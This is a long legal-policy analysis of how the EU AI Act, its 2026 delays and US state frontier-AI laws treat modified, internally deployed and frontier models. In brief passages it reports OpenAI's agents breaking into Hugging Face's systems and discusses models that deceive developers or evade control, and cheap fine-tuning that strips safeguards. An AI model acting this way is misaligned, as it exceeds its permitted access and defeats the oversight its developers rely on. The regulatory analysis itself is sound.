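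The guidelines set out systemic-risk duties only for those who modify models already in the systemic-risk class. But the annex requires providers to include the compute behind any existing parameters they build on, and the Act applies its systemic-risk presumption to every provider whose model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. On that reading, a modifier that does enough training to count as a provider must add the original model's compute to its own, and the presumption applies if the total exceeds 10^25. The guidelines' section on modifiers has no rule for several companies that modify a model one after another, each staying below the one-third threshold.

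### The duties of a modifier

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary GPAI model takes on the same kinds of duties as the original developer, but only for its own changes. It must:

- document the modification, including new sources of training data, for the AI Office and for companies that build the model into their products;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law in the data it used for the modification;
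- publish a summary of that data;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere.

If the modifier releases the result under a free and open-source licence that meets the Commission's conditions, its only remaining obligations are the copyright policy and the data summary. The company in the 40% case could therefore spend more than a million dollars changing a model and have to provide little more than these two documents.

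The duties are much heavier if the original is a systemic-risk model. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full systemic-risk duties, which include protecting the model against theft. The draft specified that the risk assessment should start afresh and cover the whole modified model, taking account of any available information about the original. The final text applies the systemic-risk duties without that specification.

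A modifier's duties therefore depend on whether the original model is in the systemic-risk class, and a model's classification can change. The Commission expects the standard for the most advanced models to rise as capabilities increase. Hacker and Holweg argued for a largely fixed standard, because a model does not become less dangerous when a better one appears. They also think developers supervise and maintain older models less carefully. The Commission's approach keeps the heavy duties for the leading models, but a company that modifies an ageing model could face lighter duties than one that made the same change a year or two earlier.

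Duties begin only when the modifier places the model on the EU market, which covers more than sales. The Commission's examples include using a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. A bank that heavily modified a model and used it only in its own loan department would probably be covered. The Act's preamble exempts a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes without these effects, but also states that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties. This weakens the argument that internal deployment escapes the Act altogether.

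A company can also become a model's provider without doing any training. If a foreign developer clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. Its duties are not limited to a modification, because it made none. Hacker and Holweg think a company should also become a provider if it puts its own name on someone else's model, although it could easily avoid this by using an invented name. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that a change of purpose can create separate duties for the system built on the model.

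### Why the Commission settled on a third

The Commission wanted a rule that companies could check themselves. In the draft, it called compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities but the best metric for legal certainty, and judged benchmarks still too immature to provide reliable criteria. A spokesperson told The Stack that many businesses in the EU do not develop their own general-purpose models. In its FAQ, the Commission says the high threshold supports innovation because most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider.

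The guidelines also explain why a modification above a third should bring duties. The Commission expects a modification this large to change the model significantly, which authorities and companies that use the model may need to know about. Such a modification probably also uses enough new data to raise copyright questions. For a systemic-risk model, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risks. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion now but expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute. It may change its approach as the market develops.

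The foreseeability argument implies that the original provider should be able to anticipate smaller changes. Relying on the provider is reasonable for systemic-risk models, whose providers must assess risks throughout the lifecycle and could test how their models behave after harmful fine-tuning. It does not work for models below that class, such as the 70-billion-parameter model. Their providers have no duty to assess systemic risk, so nobody is obliged to anticipate what a modifier might do. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's estimates are in this group.

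The relative criterion also lets companies make very large modifications to the largest models without becoming providers. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a modifier could use up to 2 × 10^25, twice the compute at which the Act presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. Under the draft, the modifier would have taken on systemic-risk duties above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission can answer that the original provider still has systemic-risk duties, but it is hard for that provider to foresee the effects of 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training on another company's data.

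### Whether compute can identify a significant change

The main objection is that the Commission's test is whether the model has changed significantly, but its criterion measures only the compute used to change it. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can remove a model's safeguards or alter its general behaviour with a tiny fraction of the threshold compute. Exceeding the threshold is good evidence that a change is significant, because few companies would use that much compute to leave a model nearly as it was, but falling below it is much weaker evidence that a change is insignificant.

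Under the guidelines, a smaller modification may still make a company a provider, because a significant change in systemic risk is enough on its own and the one-third criterion is only indicative. Technology's Legal Edge reads the guidelines as calling for a case-by-case assessment of the degree of change. But in its FAQ the Commission describes the threshold as if it were decisive, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed a third. The guidelines also expressly provide for exceptional models on either side of the 10^23 criterion, but contain no matching provision for modifiers. A company that deliberately strips the safeguards from a model for less than 100 dollars could therefore argue that the FAQ puts it outside the rule. The Commission could reply that the company had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, and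 only a court could settle the dispute authoritatively.

Hacker and Holweg argue that those who modify GPAI models should have duties of their own. The Act's article on changes of responsibility covers high-risk systems, not GPAI models, and the preamble's remark about fine-tuning could refer only to the original provider. They reject that interpretation because the original provider often does not know that anyone is fine-tuning its model. In their example, an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech to make a much more dangerous chatbot. The chatbot is not a high-risk system, so if only original providers had duties, nobody would have to evaluate it. They were writing about the April draft, but the final guidelines can lead to the same result, because training a model on hate speech would take very little compute.

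They instead propose a test that combines a compute threshold with consequence scanning, a structured exercise in which a team lists a product's intended and unintended effects. A modification that introduces or amplifies a risk could then count as substantial even if it took little compute. They also recommend failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, frequent and easy to notice they are. In one of their examples, a model falsely accuses a law professor of misconduct, hypothetically because its fine-tuning data contained several news reports of similar accusations at the same organisation. Such a mistake could ruin someone's reputation regardless of how much compute the fine-tuning used.

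The hybrid test gives companies less certainty than a compute ratio. A small company can calculate a ratio in an afternoon, but two companies that carry out consequence scanning honestly may disagree about whether they have amplified a risk. Hacker and Holweg would offer small and medium-sized companies simpler ways to comply, and would have the original provider and the modifier each test their own version of the model. They also propose a database of GPAI models and modifications, which would help regulators learn of modified models, since they often do not know these exist. But the test relies on the modifier to look for the right risks, which may lie outside its own field.

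Measuring the change directly would avoid some of this. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes two approaches. One compares the original and modified models, either by their scores across a range of abilities or answer by answer. The other relies on proxies such as the compute and data used in the modification. The European Commission (2025) says the collection that includes this study informed its guidelines, which use the proxy approach.

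Anyone who modifies an open-weight model could compare it directly with the original, because they have both versions. But deciding which differences matter is difficult. Teaching a model medical shorthand, for example, changes many of its answers, so a rule that counted every difference would cover most useful fine-tuning.

A company that modifies a model but stays below the one-third criterion can still be sued, because the Commission's guidelines interpret only the AI Act, not liability law. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may be liable for defects. They want the two laws to use the same test, so that every new provider would also be a new manufacturer. If courts adopted the one-third criterion, most modifiers would avoid both the manufacturer's liability and the provider's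 duties. If courts used a broader test, a company could be a manufacturer without being a provider, and injured people could sue it even though no regulator had supervised the change.

The criterion may also shift when the Commission changes the 10^25 threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed reviewing the threshold as a priority for the year. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

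Raising the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP would, oddly, make it easier for some modifiers who do not know the original model's training compute to become providers. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would normally leave the systemic-risk class, and the fixed value for modifying it would fall from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A modifier could then become the provider of the modified model by using one-hundredth of the compute, though with lighter duties. To prevent this, the Commission would have to revise the fixed values at the same time.

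## EU model rules enforced before the rules for high-risk uses, 2026

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act based duties on a system's intended purpose, and lawmakers added the rules for GPAI models during the negotiations. The GPAI rules became enforceable first, on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of those models. Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, had been due to begin the same day, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them.

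### The new dates

The European Union's Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses. Duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, education, credit, law enforcement and migration, now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and toys, begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Lawmakers explained that the technical standards for meeting the duties were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

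The Omnibus's grace period will exempt some systems for much longer. A provider that lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling the same type without meeting them until it makes a "significant change to the design". A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. The preamble does not explain whether replacing the general-purpose model inside a product counts as a significant change. Software companies replace these models often, so the answer could determine how long many exemptions last. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, it is also unclear whether the delay applies to public authorities that operate high-risk systems.

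### Intended purpose and Article 25

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what its provider intends it for. Under draft guidelines the Commission published on 19 May 2026, the evidence of that intention is the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation.

General assistants rarely have a listed purpose, but the draft guidelines are stricter about systems with many purposes. According to Mondaq, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. This would close much of the gap for general assistants, except that a provider can stay outside the high-risk category by ruling out recruitment, credit scoring and the other listed uses in its terms of use. That exclusion should count for less if the company's advertisements show a personnel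 department using the product, since advertisements are also evidence of intended purpose.

The draft guidelines also rule out some other ways to avoid the high-risk classification. According to another note on Mondaq, having a person review the output does not change the classification, because it does not change the system's purpose. If several systems together influence a decision about someone, the Commission will assess them as one system, so a company cannot avoid the classification by splitting a high-risk task among several AI agents. Systems that only do preparatory work, such as pointing a human to relevant documents, can be exempt, but a system that makes a specific recommendation cannot use this exemption. The Commission may still change the guidelines.

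Article 25 of the Act covers changes made to a system after its provider has sold it. A deployer, distributor or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Changing the purpose requires no technical modification, whereas the Commission's one-third criterion for modified models is based on the amount of training, regardless of purpose.

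### A general assistant that ranks job applicants

Suppose 400 people apply for a job. The personnel department uploads their applications to a general-purpose AI assistant and asks for a ranking, and a manager interviews the top 40. The draft guidelines treat ranking applicants as high-risk, even when a manager is involved. An assistant that only wrote the job advertisement might be exempt.

The table shows who would be the provider of the high-risk system once the duties apply, assuming the company selling the assistant also trained the model behind it.

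| How the employer got the system | Provider of the high-risk system | Who supervises that provider |
|---|---|---|
| Bought an assistant whose seller excludes no uses | The assistant's seller | The Commission's AI Office |
| Bought an assistant whose seller forbids use in recruitment | The employer, under Article 25 | A national authority |
| Bought a recruitment tool that another company built on the model | The company that built the tool | A national authority |

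Supervision differs because the Omnibus gives the AI Office sole charge of most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model. National authorities supervise the employer in all three cases.

The employer's position is worst in the second case. As a provider, it would have to manage the system's risks, document how the system works and assess whether it conforms to the Act, although it has never seen the training data. Article 25 normally requires the seller, as the original provider, to help with information and technical access, but not if the seller clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The seller's ban on recruitment therefore makes the employer a provider and frees the seller from helping it.

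This result is defensible because the employer ignored a clear instruction, and the prospect of taking on a provider's duties should push it towards a tool made for recruitment. This use is hard to detect, though, because an employee can paste 400 applications into a chat window without telling the employer or a regulator. The seller might notice from its own records, but it has little reason to look for a use it has already forbidden.

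None of these duties apply yet. The Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25, so until 2 December 2027 an employer can change an assistant's purpose without becoming its provider. The Commission can already ask the developer of the underlying model for its technical documentation, but that documentation will not contain anything about the 400 applicants.

### What protects applicants and patients in the meantime

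Data-protection law still applies, and the European Union confirmed in the Omnibus that the AI Act does not affect it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this restriction to credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA where lenders relied heavily on them. If the manager in the example never opens the 360 lower-ranked applications, the ranking has arguably decided those cases. An employer can avoid the restriction by having someone properly assess every application. Under the draft guidelines, the system would still be high-risk even with that review, so from 2027 the two laws will treat human involvement differently.

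EU equality law prohibits discrimination in recruitment whether a person or a program causes it. Suppose half of 400 applicants are women, and the top 40, who get interviews, are 28 men and 12 women. Then 14% of the men and 6% of the women get an interview. A rejected woman who could show those figures would have good grounds for a claim, and the employer would then have to prove that it had not discriminated. But she knows only that she was rejected, and the employer, which has the data, may never have calculated the rates.

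The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives a similar reason for having the Act. Existing law offers "some protection", but it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, and so to judge whether it treated a job applicant unfairly. The Commission proposed the Act, so it could be expected to find existing law inadequate, but the example supports its view. The postponed duties would require checks and records before a system ranks applicants, while equality law mostly depends on someone complaining afterwards.

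The Omnibus partly remedies this by allowing providers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The employer could use this permission to test the assistant now, but the Omnibus explicitly creates no obligation to do so. Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights also keep any existing powers to demand information directly from companies.

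Patients have more protection than job applicants during the delay, because many medical products must pass a check before they are sold. The medical-software company in the earlier example must already comply with medical-device law if it sells its model for diagnosis. The AI Act is meant to add requirements for problems particular to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness. Until August 2028, medical-device assessors can consider these problems only as far as the older law allows. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, covers software and lets people claim for injuries. It does not cover discrimination, so it would not help a rejected applicant.

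Some of the Act's rules on uses are already in force. Eight prohibitions, including one on emotion recognition at work, took effect in February 2025. Another applies from 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

The new prohibition is unusual because it does not depend on the provider's intended purpose. A provider may not sell a general image generator if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The prohibition also covers open-source releases, although what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system. Under the preamble, safeguards should withstand foreseeable circumvention done "without significant technical modification". A provider could therefore argue that fine-tuning away the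 safeguards is a significant modification, and that it is not responsible for an open-weight model modified this way. The prohibition still applies to anyone who uses the modified model to make the images, regardless of compute.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office began using its powers over model providers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, probably from direct knowledge, because Mätzler's firm represents GPAI providers. A note on Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be wrong, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent them. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible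 for technology, which she published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

According to Mondaq, there were two kinds of requests. One covered model safety and security, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, and sought that summary and an explanation of how they comply with copyright law. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests, while Borak gives the same figure for the requests as a whole and says the companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

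The Commission did not publish the names of the companies that received requests, but Virkkunen told dpa in October that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, as *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that she had said earlier that the Commission did not write to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some. The lack of a request therefore does not show that the Commission considers a company's models safe.

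The letters were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, a company does not have to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Requests to GPAI providers are instead based on Article 91, and Mondaq warns that ignoring one can lead to a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. Virkkunen also described the requests as binding. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

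Every GPAI provider has to publish a training summary, so the copyright requests could reach companies whose models are far below 10^25 FLOP. Mätzler reports that only providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about Article 55, which requires them to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks. The developer of a strong open-weight model just under the threshold might have to explain which books it trained the model on, but not whether the model can help someone attack a hospital's computers.

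Companies that build on GPAI models can now also complain to the AI Office if a model's provider breaks its duties, for example by withholding technical documentation. The AI Office can then request information from the provider. This could help the medical-software company, which has to assess a product built on a model it did not train. The European Commission still says it prefers to check compliance through informal talks with providers, so formal requests may remain a second step.

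### Models that a company keeps for itself

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, a research model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes this finding from OpenAI's report and argues that companies cannot assume the AI Act does not cover such models.

The most detailed version of the argument predates the incident. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, examines both sides and calls the question open because the Act does not expressly mention internal deployment. The argument for coverage begins with AI systems. The Act applies to providers that put a system into service in the EU, and it defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for one's own use. A company that gives its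 European staff an internal coding assistant arguably puts that system into service.

Covering the assistant as a system would achieve little, since AI research is not a listed high-risk use. The heavier duties apply to systemic-risk models and depend on the model being placed on the market. Under the Act's preamble, if a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should also count as being on the market.

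*Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide from the law firm Weil, takes the preamble's exemption for inessential internal processes to mean that internal models are generally outside the Act. The preamble also says that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties. This could mean that the exemption never applies to them, or only that they get no lighter treatment once they are on the market. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but cannot create duties by itself, so the argument would be stronger if it rested on the Act's articles alone.

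Even the narrower reading might cover some research models. A company that uses an internal model to write much of the code for its commercial products would struggle to argue that this work is inessential. It could try to claim the Act's exemption for systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo thinks this exemption covers only systems whose sole purpose is research, and that a separate exemption covers testing before a company puts a system to internal use. It is less clear whether building the next commercial model counts as scientific research.

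The definition also refers to own use "in the Union", and a company in California that runs a model on American servers for American staff does not obviously meet that condition. The Act applies to foreign companies too when people use a system's output in the EU, which would cover an internal assistant's reports if a European office relied on them. It is much less clear that a break-in to a European company's computers counts as using the output there.

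The uncertainty matters less for models that a company later releases. Most providers of such models have signed a code of practice that requires them to assess systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including before release, and to report how they have used the model to develop or evaluate other models. But the AI Office may learn of a risk only after months of internal use. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. A company that never releases a model can also argue that the code's duties never began.

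CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on their incidents before the news became public. Both companies sell models in the EU, so the Commission could question them about the break-ins without deciding whether the Act covers a model that its developer never sells.

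## American laws aimed at the largest developers, 2025 to 2026

In the EU, the provider of a general-purpose model trained with 10^24 FLOP has at least a few duties. American state laws passed since 2025 on the most advanced models set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP and place no duties on the developers of smaller models. The first was California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York and Illinois now have similar laws.

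Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for relying on cost and computation, yet SB 53 uses the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test. The main difference is that SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, while SB 53 mainly requires them to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, follow what they publish and report serious incidents. SB 53's lighter burden is close to Heim and Koessler's advice that a crude measure like compute should trigger only light duties.

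### One definition in three states

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, contains the definitions that the other states followed. A frontier model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. A frontier developer is a developer that has trained, or begun to train, such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

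New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* notes that it also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million, a clause the amended text lacks. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature had agreed to change it. She signed the amendments, which align the law with California's, on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

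Illinois' SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
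| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Reports required |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Large developers |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |
| Later fine-tuning | Counts toward 10^26 | Counts toward 10^26 | Probably the same |

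The dates for Illinois come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes SB 315 as modelled on California's law, so it probably treats fine-tuning the same way. Crowell & Moring also notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use. The firm counts only a handful of models above 10^26 today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027.

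Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must cover the model's languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, and must do so within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, review it yearly, and summarise their risk assessments in each transparency report.

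New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the New York State Senate, also requires a large developer to file a statement of its ownership and contacts with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of revenue, compared with up to 3% in the EU. New York's penalties apply only to large developers, so a frontier developer with less revenue must report incidents but would not face these penalties for failing to.

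### Who becomes a developer by fine-tuning

Executive Order 14110 left unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold. SB 53 explicitly counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. If a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later applies 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model and the company a frontier developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also interprets the law as counting cumulative compute. New York's law uses the same words. Neither law mentions compute used to generate training data, which the EU counts in many cases.

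On the most natural reading of SB 53, a small company can fine-tune someone else's frontier model without becoming a frontier developer. Suppose it uses 10^24 operations, which cost about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's price, to fine-tune an open-weight model that took 1.2 × 10^26 to train. The result probably counts as a frontier model, because more than 10^26 operations went into it. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use", and this company has used about a hundredth of the threshold.

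The opposite result is arguable because the definition refers to the compute rules for frontier models, which include the original training run. But then anyone who trained a frontier model further would qualify, and the words about the person's own compute would add nothing. The legislature also said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. Even if a court adopted the broader reading, a company with less than $500 million in revenue would have only the light duties.

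To become a frontier developer by fine-tuning alone, a company would therefore have to use at least about 10^26 operations itself, at a cost of about $70 million. That much compute is more than three times SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning.

The same wording means a model can be a frontier model without having a frontier developer. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the total passes 10^26, but neither company has used that much itself. The European Commission's one-third rule leaves a similar gap just above 10^25.

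SB 53 gives the original developer some responsibility for what others may do with its model, because it counts releasing a model for other people to modify as deployment. A large developer must therefore summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk before it publishes a frontier model's parameters. SB 1047 would have required the developer to explain how it would test for the effects of other people's fine-tuning, but none of the ten subjects that a framework must address under SB 53 expressly concerns those effects. A company could arguably comply with SB 53 by assessing only the version it releases, with its refusals intact.

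### Strong models and serious incidents outside the state laws

The framework and reports that SB 53 requires cover only a developer's frontier models. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5's training used less than 10^26 operations. If so, a similar model released today would need no transparency report, even if its developer had trained a larger but weaker one. If the developer learned of a serious incident with the smaller model, the law would encourage it to report the incident but not require it to.

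Under the revenue test, a laboratory that raised several billion dollars from investors and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but sold almost nothing, would have to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents. It would not have to write a safety framework or assess catastrophic risks. New York's original bill would have counted it as a large developer, because that bill's test was spending more than $100 million on training frontier models. Revenue is easier for an outsider to check than spending on compute, but it is a poor guide to what a laboratory can build.

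SB 53 regulates internal deployment more strongly than the EU's rules do. Its duties apply when a developer trains a model, whether or not it sells the model. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In New York, a developer needs the regulator's agreement to use a different schedule.

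Incidents during internal use are less likely to reach the regulator. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face would probably not qualify on that ground, but it might if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

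The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. If a criminal gang directs a model throughout an attack on a power grid, the definition probably does not apply, because the gang provides human oversight.

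The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify it.

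### Medical devices and automated decisions

American federal agencies and the states still regulate uses of AI, each in its own field. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device by its intended use, so software sold for diagnosing disease is normally a medical device whatever model it runs on, including a fine-tuned one. The medical-software company from the earlier example would usually need the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear or approve its product before selling it in the United States.

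If the company later retrained the model in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it would usually have to go back to the FDA, unless the agency had already accepted a plan for such changes. This requirement does not depend on the amount of compute, so even a $30 fine-tuning job can require a new review if it changes how the product diagnoses patients. The Commission's one-third criterion misses this kind of change.

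This approach is limited by a product's intended use. Congress has exempted some software that advises doctors, provided they can check the basis of its recommendations themselves. A general assistant whose seller makes no medical claims is normally not a device, even when patients describe their symptoms to it. The FDA regulates products, not the practice of medicine, so a doctor who relies on such an assistant answers mainly to state medical boards and malpractice law.

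People have weaker protection when AI is used in decisions about jobs and loans. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI systems that play a substantial part in such decisions. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the act with a notice-based law on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that favours strong state laws, complained that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

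A rejected job applicant can at least learn from a notice that software ranked her, but she would have to bring a claim afterwards, as under EU equality law.

### Who falls under neither

The table applies both kinds of rule to particular cases. It assumes that SB 53 has the more natural meaning for modifiers.

| Actor | State laws on frontier models | Rules for uses |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that trains with 2 × 10^26 operations and has $100 million in revenue | Basic report and incident reports only | None for the model itself |
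| Developer of an open-weight model trained with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, such as Kimi K2.5 | None | None for the model itself |
| Company that adds 2 × 10^25 operations to another company's 9 × 10^25 | None | Only if it sells the result for a regulated use |
| Person who strips the safeguards from a frontier model and publishes it | None | None |
| Company that sells a fine-tuned model for diagnosis | None | FDA rules on medical devices |
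| Employer that ranks applicants with a general assistant | None | Discrimination law, and notice rules in some states |

Criminal and liability law still apply to everyone in the table. They offer reasonable protection against the employer and the medical company, whose victims can usually identify them. They offer less protection against a person who publishes a stripped model, because the people who misuse it may be anonymous and releasing it may be legal. The most important omission is the developer of an open-weight model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, since such models are now only months behind the best closed ones.

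### The federal order of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the House of Lords debated whether the United Kingdom needed an AI law. Baroness Alexander of Cleveden said the Trump administration had that week issued an order "compelling new AI frontier models to be submitted for review", according to Hansard (2026), the record of Parliament's debates. She asked whether the British government would also mandate testing before release, "as the US has now done".

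The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June, makes this voluntary. It told agencies to design a framework within 60 days under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies as a "covered frontier model" and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Lord Taylor of Warwick read it correctly in the same debate, when he asked the minister to go further than the Americans and make review mandatory.

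Even this voluntary review met resistance. The White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May and then postponed it, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, but some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

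Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of cyber capability rather than compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could therefore qualify if it were good enough at hacking. But the developer would have to volunteer it, and The Next Web reported that the White House framework for reviewing cyber risks leaves out open models. The tests do not measure help with biological weapons. Because the tests are classified, a company that fine-tunes a model has no public standard for checking whether its changes matter.

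The accord that the White House reached with leading AI companies in September 2026 is voluntary too. Neither the accord nor the June order lets anyone outside the government and the participating companies require a review. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which covers misuse of any model, but only after it happens.

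### Attempts to override the state laws

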